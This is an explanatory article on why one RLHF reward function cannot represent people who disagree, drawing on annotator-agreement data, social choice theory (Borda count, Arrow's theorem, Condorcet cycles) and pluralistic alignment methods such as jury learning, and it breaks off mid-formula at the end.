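# Why a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society

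## What the claim says, and the evidence that people disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people approve of. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned from a large body of text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments by giving each answer a score, and further training makes the first model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

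The people who compare answers often disagree. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed the method's weaknesses and listed this among the fundamental ones: "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." A reward function gives each answer to a prompt one number, with a higher number meaning a better answer. Their one-paragraph argument combines a point of logic, which no engineering can remove, with claims about how developers currently train models, which could change.

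### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts with annotators, people who judge model answers to produce training data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

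The developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Inferring scores from annotators' choices requires an assumption, usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores.

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

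Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the reward model is used to train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability. The policy can therefore give one answer almost every time even if annotators only narrowly preferred it.

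### The argument and its logical core

Casper and colleagues start from the premise that people have different preferences. Their argument requires these differences to last, since differences caused by lapses of attention would average out. They add that a reward model gives each answer a single score, whoever is judging. Training on pooled judgments then treats differences between annotators as noise. They conclude that "the majority wins" when preferences differ, and that under-represented groups may lose.

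The usual notation for feedback, f(H, x, ε), reflects the premise about noise. H is a human, x is the example and ε is random error. Because the formula includes only one human, a second annotator's disagreement with the first can be represented only as error.

Suppose that for some prompt x, Ana prefers answer A to answer B, and Ben prefers B to A. A reward function r that orders the pair correctly for Ana must have r(x, A) > r(x, B), and one that orders it correctly for Ben must have r(x, B) > r(x, A). No single function can satisfy both, so more data or a larger network would not help.

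The proof is about ordering, and a single score can still carry some information about a split. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the formula turns that gap back into 60%. But the score holds no trace of who the other 40 are, or even of whether they exist. A hundred people who all lean slightly towards A, and pick it 60% of the time, produce the same data and the same gap. In the divided population the score puts the wrong answer on top for 40 people, and in the wavering one for nobody. (With more than two answers "the majority wins" is only roughly right, because the pooled scores then follow an old voting rule, the Borda count.)

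### How much annotators disagree, and why

As evidence for lasting differences, Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three projects. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the lowest rate, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group whose judgments OpenAI didn't use for training agreed on 77.3%. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

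These rates alone cannot establish the premise. Suppose all annotators share the same values and each errs on 16% of comparisons. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. Annotators who never err but split 84 to 16 on every comparison would agree at the same rate.

One result from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* counts against large differences between people's judgments, at least within a narrow pool. The developers divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, less than three percentage points below the 72.4% for contractors whose judgments were in the training data. But OpenAI had recruited the fifth group through the same vendors as the others, so the test reveals little about people outside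 the pool.

To separate error from disagreement, researchers need several judgments of the same item and the reasons behind them. Those who work on language data have argued about this for years, because the standard practice in their field was to take a majority vote and treat the result as the truth. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces the early criticism to Aroyo and Welty, who questioned in 2015 whether a crowdsourced label has one true value. This criticism led to perspectivism, the view that annotator disagreement is useful information that datasets and models should keep. Part of the case for it is fairness, since a majority vote can erase minority views before any model is trained on them (Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2021, cited by Casper and colleagues).

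Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into the data (an ambiguous text), the task (unclear instructions, a fine-grained scale) and the annotator. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. The random part is not small, given a 2025 result they report from Abercrombie and colleagues, in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

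*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of disagreement in the kind of preference data RLHF uses. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Leaving aside cases with only ties and slight preferences, annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and labelled the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

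| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

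The perspectivists are right that most of the disagreement was not carelessness, but much of it was not a clash of values either. Some of it came from preferences about length, which users can state, and from ambiguous prompts, which call for a clarifying question. Disputes over safety and refusals fit the argument best, but they were common in one dataset and nearly absent from the other.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry reward models gave the winning answer about as large a lead on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Part of the reason is that developers often reduce the votes to a majority label before training, but the problem remained when the researchers trained on every individual vote. By the formula above, an even split should produce a gap of zero, so this is a failure of current practice in addition to the logical limit.

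### Who prefers which answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early attempt to link preferences to the people who hold them. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model, then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 models. Two conversations were on any subject, two on something that mattered to the participant, and two on something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, with every rating tied to a pseudonymous profile.

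People in the survey largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average on a 100-point scale. Ratings for the importance of value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely. Ratings of the models also differed between groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Different topics could explain some of this, but Kirk and colleagues also found groups of people who had written nearly the same prompt, and their ratings still differed. In one such group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists.

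In another experiment, the researchers let a sample of people pick the model with the highest average rating, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the US population appeared to do better on average than when 100 representative Americans chose, even though non-white participants did worse. No model won a majority. The most popular one in the US sample was the top choice 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

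PRISM's prompts were deliberately controversial, so they produced more disagreement than ordinary use would. Even random samples of 100 people gave noticeably different rankings, which makes the regional differences uncertain. The participants also still skewed white, Western and educated.

In a newer and larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in pairs, talking to them about whatever they liked. Age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first overall and on each of the study's five criteria, which suggests that people can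 rank models quite differently and still mostly agree on the best one.

Demographic groups are also a crude way to describe who disagrees. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a personal correction for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, using a slope and an offset to translate a shared reward model's score into that person's ratings. This cut the error in predicting new ratings by 8.58% compared with one correction for everybody, so the differences between raters persist from one rating to the next. Six traits, including age, education and politics, explained almost none of these differences. The only link that held up was between gender and the offset, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. However, the finding supports the premise less than it appears to, because a correction of this kind stretches or shifts a person's scale and almost never changes the order of two answers. Raj therefore measured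 lasting rating habits rather than the kind of conflict that divides Ana and Ben.

### Who the annotators were, and whose opinions models reflect

If the majority's preferences win, the make-up of the annotator pool determines whose preferences those are. The early pools did not resemble the public. OpenAI's labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American, and the researchers wrote that labelers should include members of affected groups. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of InstructGPT's labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, that roughly half were between 25 and 34, and that 68% of Anthropic's evaluators were white. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers, who might not reflect the system's users.

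Beyond demographics, OpenAI chose labelers partly for their agreement on rankings, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Choosing them this way tends to remove dissent before anyone measures it. The same work reports that OpenAI has disclosed few details since, and that by January 2024 users in 193 countries could send feedback.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large measurement of whether such pools affect the finished models. The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the probability each model gave each option with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. A score of 1 meant a perfect match. Models tuned on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Tuning lowered the match with both liberals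 and the very conservative, but much more with the very conservative. The untuned davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with the very conservative, while OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, Mormons and the widowed. The researchers also observed that no model can score 1 with every group, because some groups, like Ana and Ben, hold irreconcilable views.

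Those models are out of date, and later results are mixed. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models' scores on the same kind of survey question, rather than a chatbot's answers. How well the models matched people in general varied a lot, from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM. Which groups they matched better or worse was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey data. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the reverse of the 2023 result. Most of the seven models dated from 2023, so these results don't cover the newest systems either.

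Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open-weight models to judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their judgments were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. All of these studies found that models match some groups better than others, but which groups they match best depends on the models and the questions.

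A reward model's scores depend on the language model it is built from as well as on pooled feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data and changed only the language model they started from. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships. Among one-word answers for the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model scored "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one "Love", though the same developer had trained both on the same data. So even a perfectly representative pool of annotators would not fully determine the score.

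### Adding the user to the function

A reward function can take the user as an input, which is a simple objection to the premise that one function gives one score whoever is judging. Let r(x, y, u) take a third input u, the user, and return the score that this user would give. This single function can rank A above B when u is Ana and B above A when u is Ben, and by construction it can represent every member of a society of any size. Developers would not need a new kind of network, since a description of the user can go into the prompt x.

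The objection succeeds against the headline claim as worded, because a single reward function cannot represent two people who disagree only when its inputs do not tell them apart. Casper and colleagues are more careful in the text beneath the headline, where they call condensing varied feedback into one reward model "without taking these differences into account" a misspecified problem.

A third input helps only if the model uses it well, and the simplest version, describing the group to the model, has worked badly. Elle found no evidence that describing the target group in the prompt moved reward models away from their existing biases. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked models to judge from a demographic profile, the judgments moved closer to those of majority groups and further from those of the minority groups named in the profile, most strongly on offensiveness. A label such as "Black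 woman, 35" can lead a model to stereotype, and Raj's figures suggest that it carries little information about the individual.

Revealing a user's demographics in the prompt can also change scores in unintended ways. In experiments from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. It gave systematically higher scores when the prompt indicated a white or male user. Raising the scores of all answers to a prompt equally would not change their ranking and would have little effect on training. But the reward model also favoured answers tailored to the prompt, and training on such scores rewards the policy for treating the groups differently. These are failures of particular models and labels. Personal reward models avoid relying on demographic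 labels because they learn from an individual's own judgments.

Even a flawless r(x, y, u) only captures what each user wants. That may be enough when Ana and Ben each talk to the model alone. But when one answer has to serve both, or when what Ana receives affects Ben, somebody must still decide how much each person's score counts.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in their Appendix B, which explains why they classed each problem as tractable or fundamental. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Their entry for this problem opens with the word "Trivial", which refers to how easy it was to classify, not how much it matters. They call it a "broader limitation of AI alignment itself" rather than one of RLHF in particular. Changing the training method does not avoid it. Developers who train a model on written principles instead of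 comparisons still have to choose the principles, and Halpern and colleagues note that such a list is itself the product of combining people's preferences. Casper and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can align one system with groups whose views conflict, a difficulty they say democracies also face.

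## How one score settles disagreements, and what voting theory proves

Training one score on many people's judgments works like an election among answers, although nobody deliberately chooses the voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule. It starts from hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. This usually includes the annotator's identity and task. For example, one Anthropic dataset mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Without the hidden context, a reward model must combine the conflicting judgments into one score.

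### The Borda count

With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another candidate answer chosen at random. Jean-Charles de Borda promoted this method for elections in the 18th century.

The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would improve the fit. At that point, the share of contests that the model predicts an answer will win equals the share it actually wins. For an answer y among m candidates z (with a contest against itself counted as a tie),

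$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that training can set each answer's score independently of the others. Real reward models learn from a few comparisons per prompt, and one network produces all the scores. The theorem therefore describes a rule that real training only approximates.

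### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so a chatbot meant to maximise the average benefit should mention the grant. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so training teaches the chatbot not to mention it.

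A better voting rule could not fix this, because the comparisons do not record how much anyone gains. If the low-income students gained only 3 units, the average benefit would be −0.2 and leaving the grant out would be right, but the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm learning only from such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

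Developers could ask for ratings instead, and fitting a score to ratings by least squares recovers the average. However, people use rating scales differently, as Raj's personal corrections showed, and they have an incentive to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 when two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, this evaluator pulls the average down from 5 to 4. Taking the median would remove this incentive, but it would again ignore how strongly people feel.

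The loss of intensity is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that comparisons rank answers by average benefit when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition because one answer matters far more to a minority than to everyone else.

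### When the majority's favourite loses

Casper and colleagues' phrase "the majority wins" is exactly right when there are two possible answers, but it can fail when there are three. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people vote on colours. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third.

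| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it beats each of the other colours head to head. Red still wins the Borda count, because everybody prefers it to green. If green drops out, blue wins by three votes to two.

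Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from these voters. After RLHF, the model named red as its favourite colour almost every time. When the researchers left green out of the data, it almost always named blue. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it used one prompt, three possible answers and almost no penalty for drifting from the original model.

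How often green appears in the comparisons also matters. If developers draw both answers in each pair at random, and draw red and blue equally often, red scores higher than blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. The sampling method can therefore change which color scores higher even when the five people's opinions stay the same. Language models make this worse because they tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Developers then have to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

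So a minority can win under RLHF, as in the colour vote, where the two people in the minority get their first choice. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and critics have long complained that this rewards blandness. It also rewards tactical voting. If the three blue supporters falsely rank green above red, the totals become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue wins.

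Common ways of preparing the data can bring majority rule back. When several people judge each pair and developers keep only the majority label, training ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule). Blue would then come first. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF also respects head-to-head majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This helps to explain why RLHF may behave better than the colour example suggests. But one label is a weak guide to what a population wants, because a randomly chosen colour voter would pick red over blue 40% of the time.

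### Arrow's theorem

The colour vote is an instance of a problem that no voting rule fully escapes. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a method for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking should meet:

- It gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
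- If everybody prefers A to B, the result puts A above B (unanimity).
- Whether A ends up above B depends only on how individuals rank A against B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always decide the result (no dictator).

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. The Borda count fails only on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding green changes nobody's opinion of red and blue, but it reverses their order in the result.

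Majority voting on each pair would keep that condition but give up consistency. Suppose one person ranks red above blue above green, another ranks green above red above blue, and a third ranks blue above green above red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

No score can reproduce a cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one majority requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between the scores. The three gaps from red to blue, blue to green and green back to red would add up to 2.08, but the gaps between three fixed numbers must add up to zero when they return to the starting number. The best-fitting scores are equal, so what the policy learns depends on chance. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a cycle like this one, the model ended up naming green every time.

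*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule lets annotators train a model democratically. The paper also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen about choices that concern only one person, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen proved that no rule can accept all combinations of preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over one such choice each.

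Mishra recommended, based on these results, that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups instead of one model aligned with everybody. The case for publishing is strong because different rules can produce different models from the same feedback. The argument from Sen is weaker for a chatbot that answers each user separately, because Sen's conflict arises only when people have preferences about one another's private choices.

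### What the theorem leaves open

Conitzer and colleagues read Arrow's theorem as a reason to choose among its conditions. In practice, they suggest relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives, which leaves many reasonable rules that can disagree sharply. In one example, 23 voters rank three options in order of preference: four vote ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
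|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Breaks a majority cycle by ignoring its narrowest victory | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules, so the choice of rule determines whose preferences prevail. Developers who use RLHF make this choice without noticing. Conitzer and colleagues propose making it openly, for example by asking a jury to rank each set of answers and combining the rankings with a stated rule before training the reward model.

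Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, question how closely RLHF resembles an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible answers are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. RLHF also has a different goal, because developers need scores for answers that nobody has judged.

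For these reasons, Dai and Fleisig argue that some of the classic conditions need rewriting and others may not apply. They call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable, because which conditions matter depends on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count suits many choices but that important moral decisions may call for majority rule.

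This reply convincingly answers the claim that Arrow's theorem makes fair aggregation impossible, but it doesn't strengthen the case for RLHF. Dependence on irrelevant alternatives is more serious in RLHF than in an election, because a sampling procedure produces the candidates, whereas an election's organisers normally fix the list before the vote. RLHF also has to score unseen answers, which creates a failure that ordinary voting rules do not have.

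### Overruling a unanimous preference

All standard voting rules, including the Borda count, respect unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can violate it. In the paper's setting, a fixed list of numbers describes each answer, and training decides only how much weight each number gets in the score. Under Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods, the learned score can favour one answer even when every annotator prefers the other.

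Their example has three clearly different answers and a near-copy of each. A majority of annotators ranks the three one way and a minority ranks them the opposite way, but everyone prefers one of the near-copies to its original. The reward function scores all six answers with the same few weights. Training picks the weights that best fit the large, disputed differences, and those weights score the preferred near-copy below its original. This error adds little to the training loss because the two answers are so similar that their scores barely differ.

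Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They assume that every annotator gives a complete ranking, and they prove that failures exist but don't estimate how common they are. Developers also often train the whole network, including the part that produces the description of each answer. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids the failure by respecting both unanimity and head-to-head majorities wherever a reward model of this kind can express the majority ranking. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry training objective can achieve the same.

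A crude description of the answers can make two different ones look identical, so they must get the same score. A more detailed description separates them, but Dong and colleagues show that it can also expose preference cycles that no score can fit. In their experiments, which included preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

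### How much benefit a single score can lose

A model should at least serve its users well on average, even if nobody insists on majority rule or Arrow's conditions. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how far RLHF can fall short of this using distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit a method delivers. A distortion of 5 means users could get as little as a fifth of the best achievable average benefit.

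Unlike the examples above, their analysis assumes that each person chooses with some randomness, following a personal Bradley–Terry model. Choices then reveal a little about how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, high-income students lose only 1 unit, so they would still pick the grant information 27% of the time, while low-income students would almost always pick it. The vote against it would fall from 80% to about 58%. But a gain of 1,000 units would look about the same as a gain of 10, because a gain of 10 already leads people to pick an answer almost every time.

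Gölz and colleagues put benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β to measure how strongly people's choices depend on them. At β = 10, a person picks the better of two answers 73% of the time when the benefits differ by 0.1, and more than 99% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Suppose that 9% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the other 91% get nothing from A and 0.02 from every other answer. Every comparison then splits about 50–50, so the data don't reveal that A's average benefit is about five times that of any other answer. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when there are many possible answers.

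RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². Even at the slower rate, it approaches twice the minimum or more. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially when the answers people compared differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give, because the scores are then least accurate where the policy has to choose. These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, and typical losses could be much smaller.

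Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum, with or without the penalty. It trains the policy on a model of pairwise preferences instead of a single score. Two policies each produce an answer, the preferred answer wins, and the goal is a policy that no rival beats on average. For one prompt and no penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a random draw among answers with odds set so that no other draw beats it on average. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiments, a method of this kind chose blue whether or not green was present, and in the cycle it chose each colour about a third of the time. They cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice.

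Nash learning shows that training on human comparisons does not require a reward function, but it offers minorities little protection. When one answer beats every other answer by a majority, a maximal lottery always picks it, so the college chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant.

Some of the lost information can be recovered. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person, unlike one, can be enough to recover the distribution of annotator types, given some assumptions about the form of their preferences. Each annotator already makes many comparisons, so developers would mainly need to record who made each one.

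## Methods that keep the disagreement in the model

If developers record who made each comparison, they can train a model to represent several views instead of merging them into a compromise. They first have to decide what the model should do with those views. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three possible goals: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

### Three kinds of pluralism

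An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question with every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a requested attribute, such as a value or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

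*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with a dispute over whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

| Goal | What the model does with the question |
|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three positions in one response |
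| Steerable | Argues consistently for the needs of people with limited mobility when a user asks for that priority |
| Distributional | Backs broad expansion in 50% of its responses, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20% |

Distributional pluralism works better for simulating survey respondents than for giving advice, because each user hears only one view. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Overton pluralism avoids both problems, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision makes fringe claims look as credible as the others. Someone must similarly decide which attributes steerable pluralism allows a model to adopt.

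A model can also match a population's overall split of opinion while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50–50 split.

Sorensen and colleagues also propose new benchmarks, because a single test score hides trade-offs just as a single reward does. A multi-objective benchmark scores each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, separately, and ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark changes the weights on the goals and tests whether the model adjusts. A jury-pluralistic benchmark measures how each member of a chosen group would rate a response, then combines the ratings with an explicit formula.

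### How pluralistic models are

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. Language models first learn to predict text by many writers, which should teach them opinions in roughly the proportions in which people write them, but RLHF is not designed to preserve those proportions. The researchers compared models before and after tuning on multiple-choice questions, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the model's answers have the same distribution as people's. Tuning raised the distance from US respondents from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA 2 13B. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the distance barely changed on the same questions and fell on a personality test, although the researchers could not confirm that the two GPT-3 versions they compared were directly related.

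*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a milder account of how tuning changes a model's answers to open-ended questions. It attributes most of the lost variety to the tuned model leaving out irrelevant and unhelpful content and giving longer answers, which combine points the untuned model would have spread over several. On this account, tuning exchanges some distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism.

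The exchange still left out many views in 2025. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. An answer's score was the share of viewpoints it covered, so an answer that covered two of the six viewpoints they found on gun control would score 0.33.

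The eight models covered 39% of viewpoints on average, compared with 17% for a hypothetical answer that satisfied exactly one viewpoint per question. Even the best answers from all eight together covered only 69%. When each viewpoint counted in proportion to its number of holders, seven of the models did worse than an answer that satisfied only the largest group, so the models did not simply side with the majority. The eight included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

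Developers can train a model directly to cover more viewpoints. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for each reference viewpoint its answer matched and for not repeating itself. Training raised the average coverage score of a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to 46.7, from 27.2 when a prompt asked for several perspectives. Machines wrote the reference viewpoints and people then reviewed them, so the score only partly measures coverage of what people think.

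This training used a single reward function, which can teach a model to present a disagreement because Ana and Ben may both approve of an answer that explains both their views. It cannot do the same when the model has to act, such as by fulfilling or refusing a request.

Steering also has gaps. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions models will argue for, found that most models did not argue for authoritarian positions on the left or right, or for views that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. Assigning personas adds more variety than depth. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 with persona prompts covered 98% of the topics in a set of human reviews, but all models covered whole perspectives much less well than single topics.

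### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts the judgments of individual annotators rather than those of a typical annotator. The designer then chooses whose predicted judgments count, and in what proportions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, for example, that an online community training a system to moderate comments could give more jury seats to users who face extra harassment.

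The choice of jury can reverse a decision. Suppose 80% of the people a comment targets find it hateful, along with 30% of everyone else. If the targeted group holds 10% of the seats, 35% of jurors find the comment hateful and it stays up. If the group holds half the seats, 55% do and it comes down. Nothing in the data shows which jury is right, so the designer has to choose. The method makes that choice visible, whereas in ordinary training the mix of views depends on which annotators happened to be hired.

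The designer also chooses how to combine the jurors' scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas in which a number α controls how much inequality matters. For n jurors with positive scores j₁ to jₙ,

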